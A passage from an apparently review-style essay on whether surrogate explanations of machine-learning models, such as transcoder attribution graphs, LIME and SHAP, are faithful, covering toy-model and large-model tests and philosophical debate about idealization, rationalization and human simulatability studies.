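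The team also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influences in the graphs was 0.72. This correlation compares only the size of the effects, not whether they raise or lower a feature.

Some of the agreement is almost automatic. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another follows from their decoder and encoder vectors, regardless of what the network's MLPs do. If the graph shows feature A activating feature B, which activates feature C, suppressing A will lower B almost by construction, so the real test is whether C falls too. In the case studies, the researchers also changed whole groups of features at once and usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest, so these tests can confirm the outline of an account but not its details.

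A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

### How a transcoder can copy a layer by the wrong steps

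A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs during training while computing them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each number it receives, using two units per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

The training inputs are mostly zeros, with a few random values between −1 and 1. On such data, a transcoder finds almost exactly the layer's own units. Olah then added repeated copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which made up 5% of the data in one run. The transcoder developed a feature that detects p as a whole and outputs p, although the layer processes p like any other input.

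This happens because the sparsity penalty favors using fewer active features. Copying the layer's method on p takes three active features, one for each 1, while one feature for the whole pattern is enough. When that feature is active on p, the three separate features must stay inactive, or the outputs would be too large.

A simplified version with invented weights shows the drawback of this shortcut. It uses only the first three inputs, which are zero or positive, so the layer returns them unchanged. The transcoder has one feature for the pattern, m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds its activation to all three outputs. It also has a separate feature for each input, which subtracts 0.6 times each of the other two inputs, as in ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and adds its activation only to its own output.

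| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder gives the correct output for the repeated input and for inputs with a single non-zero number. If those make up nearly all the training data, its average error is small. But near p, changing one input changes all three of the transcoder's outputs, and it fails badly when exactly two inputs are 1.

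In Olah's experiments, a feature for the whole pattern appeared only with both a repeated input and a penalty on activity, and its strength depended on the product of the two. Such a feature can be correct, because language models do memorise some passages and a good transcoder should have features for them. But finding one doesn't show whether the network memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

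Olah's proposed remedy compares responses as well as outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes. At p, the layer's Jacobian links each output only to its own input, while the transcoder's links all three inputs to all three outputs. Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖².

Calculating this in full takes a lot of compute for a large layer, so Olah estimated it from how the two layers responded to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, the extra term removed the feature for p, but the features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted.

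Olah presents these results as preliminary and describes two difficulties. A transcoder can exploit the new term by using features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a network spreads many concepts over shared neurons, its Jacobian includes side effects of the sharing that an explanation should leave out.

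### Skipping a step between layers

Cross-layer transcoders can also merge steps that the network performs in sequence. Suppose a network uses A to compute B in one layer and uses B to compute C in the next. A transcoder feature that detects A can write both B and C directly, so the graph shows no effect of B on C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this in a small logical network whose real steps were known.

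The penalty in the loss encourages a single feature to write to several layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, writing vectors of the same length to three more layers increases the length of its concatenated decoder vector only from 1 to √4 = 2. Activating a separate feature in each of those three layers would add three more penalties.

Merging steps also makes the graphs readable, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produce long chains in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the Copenhagen features to a few in the first layer. The shorter graph is a harmless summary if the later layers only repeat and amplify the same information. But if the Copenhagen and Denmark features really reinforce each other in the network, the graph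 misrepresents how the network reaches the answer.

### Familiar data and new data

Research from before transcoders came into use found a similar risk in simplifying a network's own internal values. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer language models on sequences of nested brackets to predict which of 20 bracket types should close next. Attention compares vectors to set how much weight each token gets. The researchers reduced these vectors in the second layer to the few dimensions along which they varied most.

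With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. A second simplified model, which put all attention on the single highest-scoring bracket, did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who studied the first simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new data, while studying the second would have led them to overestimate it.

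The compressed vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That was often enough for familiar sequences, but the network needed finer distinctions for harder ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same effect in another small network. Keeping two components of that network's internal values preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

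Friedman and colleagues also trained models to complete Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The simplified models again matched the originals less well on the unfamiliar languages. The gap was larger when the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code than when it predicted common keywords. The models were small, and the team simplified one component at a time.

### Tests on larger models

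Later studies compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in larger networks. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that for Anthropic's 18-layer model, the match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. The design limits the match, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, however many the original layer responds to. The team's alternative switches on whole linear transformations instead of single vectors, and its Jacobian matched the original's considerably better.

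Lindsey and colleagues also question the account of addition. The transcoder has a separate feature for each small fact, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. Like the child with the printed multiplication table, the transcoder may therefore be looking up answers that the network calculates.

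*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, many of the most frequently active features were close copies of single neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was also about 0.3 using only the copies, but 0.05 using only the remaining features.

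Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained two transcoders with a million features each that differed only in their random starting values. About 22,000 features appeared in both, and roughly half of these were copies of neurons. This is the Rashomon effect within a single layer. Transcoders with the same training data and objective break the layer's computation into different features, so most of those features cannot be the network's own units.

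Lower reconstruction error didn't guarantee a better replacement either. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a simple linear correction for their combined output. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore has little effect on the model's behaviour.

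There is more direct evidence for the features that copy neurons. In a study of addition, removing the contributions of such features reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The other transcoder features may still be useful for interpreting a network, since they detect specific pairs of words, which individual neurons in most models don't. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts. Their Jacobian comparison covers only very small changes, so it doesn't show how well these features predict the effects of larger interventions.

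### What internal access adds

A surrogate trained on internal values can be tested one layer at a time. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to reproduce what further training changed in a reasoning model. The study checks whether the internal values match, then replaces some of the target model's layers with the surrogate's and runs the mixed model. Without one term in the training loss, the internal values still matched closely, but the mixed models' outputs diverged much more. Small average errors in the internal values can therefore have large effects on the layers that use them. A surrogate fitted only to final outputs can't be tested this way because it has no layers to exchange.

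Parts of the original that stay in the surrogate keep their mechanism, but the surrogate doesn't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues keep the original model's attention in their surrogate, so their graphs don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. They gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but omits the likely reason the model attended to that word, which is that "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph also leaves out how the model identified the correct option.

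Working directly with a network's neurons avoids the risk that a transcoder learns features the network doesn't have. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders did, and introduced a method for tracing a model's computations through them. But a readable graph still has to leave out most neurons, and many of those it keeps respond to more than one concept. Researchers must still test whether the omitted neurons matter and whether the labels on the others describe what they do.

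## Can a surrogate that works differently still explain?

Most commonly used surrogates have no parts that correspond to anything inside the target model. For example, LIME may approximate a neural network with a weighted sum of six words, though nobody thinks the network works that way. Critics conclude that such a surrogate gives only a rationalization, a plausible story about a decision that a different process produced. Their opponents reply that physicists also use a false model to explain gases.

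### The rationalization objection

Rudin (2018) wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." If a simple surrogate matched the black box perfectly, people could use the surrogate instead, so as long as there is a reason to keep the black box, the surrogate must differ from it somewhere. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. People who can't tell whether a particular explanation is correct can't trust it, and so can't trust the black box either.

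This argument is too strong in one respect. Someone who wants a decision explained usually knows what the decision was and can check whether the surrogate makes the same one, so the 10% of disagreements can be detected. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "With £5,000 more income, this application would have succeeded" may be exactly true of a network and still leave out nearly everything about it.

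Rudin thinks it matters more that a surrogate can give the wrong reason even where its outputs match the black box's, as with the lending surrogate that uses insurance instead of home ownership. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", and would rather replace the black box with a readable model wherever possible. For example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS does.

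*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar criticism about medicine. The reasons a surrogate gives may not be the actual reasons for a prediction, or even causally related to them. Doctors who accept these reasons get "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better than before. That can be worse than ignorance, because simple explanations may make people overconfident.

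Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. A surrogate works by a different procedure from its target.
2. A surrogate is imperfectly faithful, so its outputs sometimes differ from the target's.
3. If both of these things are true of a surrogate, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

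The conclusion is that surrogates do not provide significant understanding, meaning only that people gain too little understanding to be useful. Fleisher deliberately makes this weaker than the original charge so that it is easier to defend. Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

The lending example suggests a harder version of the first premise, in which a surrogate may depend on different inputs from its target. A defence of models that use different procedures doesn't automatically cover this case.

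### Surrogates as idealized models

Fleisher's main comparison is with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T through a constant R. The model behind the law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. Real molecules do take up space and attract one another, and at high pressure the law predicts poorly. But a student who learns the law understands something new about why a sealed syringe becomes harder to push. If a model can be false about the procedure and inaccurate in places and still produce understanding, the third premise is false.

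Of course, plenty of false models explain nothing. Fleisher therefore describes three benefits of good idealizations and argues that LIME has all of them.

Idealizations simplify. The ideal gas law is easier to use than the van der Waals equation, which accounts for interactions between molecules. Similarly, a LIME model is simple enough that a person could work through it with pen and paper. Fleisher admits that simplicity is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can invent a simple falsehood.

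Idealizations also show which factors make no difference. Setting the interactions between gas molecules to zero indicates that physicists can ignore them at low pressure. LIME likewise greys out the parts of a photograph that it treats as irrelevant.

Finally, simplifications help people focus on one causal pattern among many. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood, and biologists explain this with a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite. Sexual reproduction and chance affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes the long-term benefit of returning favours easier to see. LIME similarly leaves out the effects of large changes to the input, which matter less to a loan applicant than the effects of small ones.

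The comparison is weakest for flagging. Physicists can put the interactions back into the gas law, as Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out. The result is a series,

PV = nRT · (1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …),

where B and C depend on the temperature and on how the molecules interact. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the first correction is only about half a percent. Physicists therefore know that the omitted interactions hardly matter under those conditions, and roughly when they begin to.

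LIME may leave out a feature only because the user asked for a short explanation. If a decision depends about equally on 20 words and the limit is six, LIME gives the other 14 a weight of zero, although they matter about as much as the six it keeps. A physicist who models a gas as if its molecules don't interact knows that they do, but a loan applicant who sees a chart with six bars can't tell which omissions are harmless. A zero weight in a LIME model is informative only if someone has checked it against the target model.

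### Does a linear surrogate isolate a causal pattern?

Fleisher calls a pattern causal if intervening on one variable changes another across a range of circumstances. Whether a linear surrogate captures such a pattern depends largely on where its data came from.

In the lending example, suppose the analyst has only past applications, which record insurance (B) but not home ownership (A). A linear surrogate gives insurance a weight of 0.90, which is the difference in approval rates between applicants with and without it. But buying insurance has no effect on the target's decision, so the surrogate reproduces most of the outputs without isolating any causal pattern in the target.

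LIME makes its own data by changing the input and running the target again, which is a series of interventions. If it switches each feature on and off independently, counts every version equally and includes a constant term in the weighted sum, the weight of feature i estimates

wᵢ = E[f(z) | do(zᵢ = 1)] − E[f(z) | do(zᵢ = 0)],

the feature's average effect on the target's output. For the lender's model, A gets a weight of 1 and B gets 0. These weights describe real causal facts about the target, so the surrogate does more than reproduce its outputs.

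However, they are facts about averages. For the classifier that needs both "free" and "prize", each word gets a weight of 1/2. That is correct on average but wrong in every individual case, because adding one word raises the output by 1 if the other is present and by 0 if it isn't.

The averages also cover artificial inputs, on which a model may behave differently. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminate on real records but switch to a harmless rule on the kind of artificial record that LIME generates. LIME then reports the harmless rule. It does change the inputs and observe how the classifier responds, but the pattern it finds doesn't apply to any real person.

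Fleisher's reply therefore succeeds against the third premise as written, because a surrogate that uses a different procedure can still give true information about which inputs matter. The reply does not defend surrogates that identify the wrong inputs. Fleisher recognises that this happens, since LIME and other methods often give different results about which features matter most. Fleisher also accepts that successful uses may be rare for now, and claims only that nothing about surrogates rules out success in principle.

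### Páez on two kinds of idealization

Páez, who values surrogates as tools for using the target model, denies that surrogates are idealizations in either of two standard senses. One is Galilean idealization, a distortion that scientists introduce because the full problem is too hard to calculate, and that they hope to remove when their methods improve. Nobody hopes to remove a surrogate's distortions, because without them it would become the target model, which the computer can already run.

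An Aristotelian idealization keeps only the factors that made a difference. Páez argues that, for a given question about a physical event, a factor either made a difference or didn't, so there should be one correct answer. But many surrogates with different features can fit the same target equally well (the Rashomon effect), so a good fit doesn't show that a surrogate's features are the ones that made a difference.

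Fleisher could answer that some idealizations are neither Galilean nor Aristotelian. The infinite population of bats isn't Galilean, because biologists don't plan to replace it with the true number, and it isn't Aristotelian, because it removes factors that make a difference. It is still one of Fleisher's main examples of a useful idealization, and Fleisher says explicitly that the argument doesn't depend on how philosophers classify idealizations.

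The argument from many surrogates also has a limited reach, because interventions on the target's inputs can often separate surrogates that tie on fidelity.

Sometimes a surrogate can't identify a single correct explanation, because the target model's decision has more than one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home or has a guarantor, and an applicant has both. "She owns a home" and "she has a guarantor" are then equally good minimal explanations. The same happens with physical events, as when two stones hit a window together and either would have broken it, so such cases are no reason to treat surrogates differently from other scientific models.

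Páez and Fleisher disagree less about the value of surrogates than about what to call them. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez accepts Rudin's claim that surrogates are always false and concludes that they are not scientific explanations, because scientific explanations must be true. In Páez's view, surrogates can still produce understanding if they are "true enough" for their users, and people show that understanding by using the system successfully. Fleisher similarly ties understanding to the ability to use information about causal patterns. Both accounts therefore need a way to tell a surrogate that is true enough from one that misleads.

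### Sullivan's rules for telling idealization from deception

The Dutch public health institute once modelled nitrogen pollution as if nitrogen from roads travelled no further than five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time, but it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. Sullivan uses the case to show that an idealization can fail even when modellers introduce it for the same reason as a successful one.

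In Sullivan's framework, we ask what an explanation is for, what kind of idealization would suit that purpose, which rules the surrogate must satisfy, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. As an example, Sullivan supposes that surrogates are meant to be the kind of model the philosopher Michael Strevens describes, one that distorts only what makes no difference. We could use three rules to test whether they succeed.

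| Rule | What must hold | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Map | g(x) = f(x) for every input x | Whether the outputs agree |
| Elimination | f(x without Y) = f(x) for every set Y of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant | Whether the target can do without those features |
| Probability | Another rule holds with a probability above a threshold t | Whether the surrogate usually meets that rule |

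The map rule requires perfect fidelity, so it has the same weakness as fidelity: a surrogate can satisfy it without showing which features the target depends on. The rule is also too strict if it covers every possible input, because the gas law would fail it at high pressure. A fairer version would apply only within the range the surrogate is meant to cover.

The elimination rule uses the target to check what the surrogate leaves out, much as physicists restore the interactions between molecules to see how much they matter. It applies to one decision at a time, which suits local surrogates. In the lending example, the surrogate leaves out home ownership as irrelevant. If an approved homeowner's application is run through the target again without the home, the target rejects it, so the surrogate fails the test.

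The result depends on how the analyst removes a feature, though. If removing home ownership means recording it as "no", nothing changes for applicants who never owned a home. The surrogate then passes for everyone the lender refused, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. An analyst should therefore try the feature's other values as well. Changing the features that the surrogate treats as relevant should also change the target's output. Without this second test, a surrogate that treats every feature as relevant would pass automatically, because there would be nothing to remove.

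With a probability rule, the analyst chooses how often a surrogate may fail. Sullivan thinks this may be acceptable for developers looking for faults in a model. But a rejected applicant usually wants the actual reason, not the most probable one.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably both distort more than they should. (SHAP, the family of methods to which KernelSHAP belongs, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.) In a comparison by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best method agreed with the black box on only about 85% of inputs, and LIME often scored lower. Both therefore fail the map rule, and Sullivan doubts that even 80% agreement would support causal claims. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly tested the elimination rule, but Slack and colleagues hid a classifier's most important feature from both methods,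 which suggests that neither satisfies the rule reliably.

One remedy is to use several methods rather than rely on a single surrogate. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds whose assumptions contradict each other, because each is good at something different. Analysts could likewise combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. Comparing LIME with SHAP might have exposed Slack and colleagues' attacks on LIME, which did not work on SHAP, but their attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. Sullivan warns that nobody has a good rule for combining conflicting explanations, and that several at once may confuse people. The approach therefore suits auditors better than applicants.

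### Can people predict the target model?

If understanding is an ability, researchers can test for it, and they need to because people's own impressions are unreliable. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a study in which people reported about as much trust in explanations with no information as in real ones. Another study found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

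The usual test is simulation, in which people predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model will do with a changed version of the input.

Someone who relies on the lending surrogate will do very well in forward simulation, but will be wrong every time in counterfactual simulation when home ownership changes but insurance doesn't, or vice versa.

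*Rules or Weights?* (2026) applies both kinds of test to surrogates. Participants see either the rules of a decision tree or the weights of a logistic regression, for either a simple task about wine quality or a more complex one about mushrooms. They predict the black box's output and, in the counterfactual task, change one attribute to get a different output. The study distinguishes predictions that are right about the black box from those that are right only about the surrogate.

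These can differ considerably. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a yes-or-no model on a share F of inputs, and a person works out the surrogate's answer correctly a share u of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the person's predictions match the target at a rate of

uF + (1 − u)(1 − F).

With F = 0.90 and u = 0.85, this is 0.78. A researcher who scored people only against the surrogate would report 0.85 instead. Bastani and colleagues guarded against this mistake by checking the diabetes tree's answers against the forest's.

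*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) examines how errors in an explanation affect people's predictions. Participants look at graphs of a quantity over time and predict whether an AI will put each one in class A or class B. A heatmap marks the part of the graph that supposedly matters. Depending on the participant's group, it overlaps with the part that really matters by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants see the AI's answer after each prediction during training, but not during the test. Every group sees a heatmap, so the study compares better explanations with worse ones and does not measure the benefit of having an explanation.

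To measure that benefit, researchers have to account for what people can predict without an explanation. Someone who knows the right answer to a question can often guess what an accurate model will say. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore asks people to predict a language model's answers first without its explanations and then with them, and tells them to give the answer they expect from the model even if they think it is wrong. These explanations come from the language model itself, so they aren't surrogates, but the same comparison would work for a surrogate.

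Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded, judged whether a model's output would rise, fall or stay similar after a change to the input. They were right 53.3% of the time when they saw only SHAP attributions, and 57.9% when they also saw a written account of the attributions. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the estimated ranges, 40–72% and 48–77%, largely overlap.

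Neither score is impressive. The output rose in 28 of the 60 test cases, so a judge who always answered "rise" would have scored 47%. GPT-4o did no better than that with SHAP attributions alone. The experiment shows that the written account added little, but we can't tell what the attributions contributed because there was no condition without any explanation.

*Quality Without Usefulness* also can't show what people would have learned, because it relies on language models as judges. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such judges can bypass the explanation. A judge that works out the likely answer from the input alone would score well even with a useless explanation. Human studies have a similar problem, but researchers can at least measure how well people predict before they see an explanation.

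Hatherley and colleagues think the evidence from studies of people is good enough to defend surrogates in medicine. They cite one study in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. In another, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with a model identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. These radiologists were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

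The first result is direct evidence of understanding, while the second is evidence only that explanations are useful, since a highlighted area might help a radiologist by drawing attention to a shadow. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made people rely on models too much or worsened the combined performance of person and model. Whether surrogates help seems to depend on the task, the people and the quality of the surrogate, so there is little reason to expect a surrogate that helps in one hospital to help in another.

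### Which purposes require the mechanism?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires more than surrogates can provide. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers had not predicted this from ordinary testing, and an explanation that highlights the label doesn't show why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images. A similar weakness in a system that scans luggage for weapons could be dangerous.

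Testing labelled apples would also have revealed the problem, without any knowledge of CLIP's units, but someone would have had to think of testing them. People need to know a model's mechanism to predict its behaviour only because they can't test every input. A surrogate fitted to ordinary photographs carries no information about labelled apples, whereas knowing the mechanism helps people guess which untested inputs might cause trouble. It also lets engineers change one behaviour inside a model and leave others alone.

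Such knowledge takes a lot of work to get. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied the units that detect curves in an image classifier, a part of the network with more than 50,000 adjustable numbers. After working out how these units build curves from lines, the team set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This version is also a surrogate, but because the team built it from an account of the steps, its success supports that account far more strongly than a fit to outputs would.

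Kästner and Crook accept that many purposes don't justify this effort. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations can tell applicants what would have changed a decision. Babic and colleagues see no problem with researchers using surrogates to generate hypotheses and then testing them. They also argue that for a system that detects irregular heartbeats, accuracy and good clinical trials matter more than an explanation. For a single what-if question, they suggest letting people query the model directly, which avoids the risk that a surrogate gives a different answer.

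Someone who owes another person a reason for a decision needs to know which inputs drove it. Fleisher says that if a lender cites low income as the reason for rejecting an applicant, income must really have been the cause. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money won't change the manager's mind. Intervening on a lending model's inputs can expose this kind of false reason without examining the model's internals. But it can't show whether a network infers an applicant's ethnicity from other details as a step toward its decision, because that depends on the network's internal states.

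Advice about what to do next also requires knowledge of the world. Sullivan notes that features depend on one another outside the model. For instance, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also loses their years with the same employer, and the lender's model may count both income and time with an employer. Even a complete account of the network's mechanism wouldn't include that connection.

For some decisions, people want to know the rule before anyone applies it. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that decides which kidney patients get scarce dialysis machines. They recommend using a readable model from the start, even if it is less accurate, because fairness requires a procedure that everyone can inspect in advance. Price (2025), reviewing later work by Babic and Cohen in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, says the US Fair Credit Reporting Act takes this approach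 to credit. A surrogate can't meet this demand, however faithful it is, because the black box would still make the decisions.
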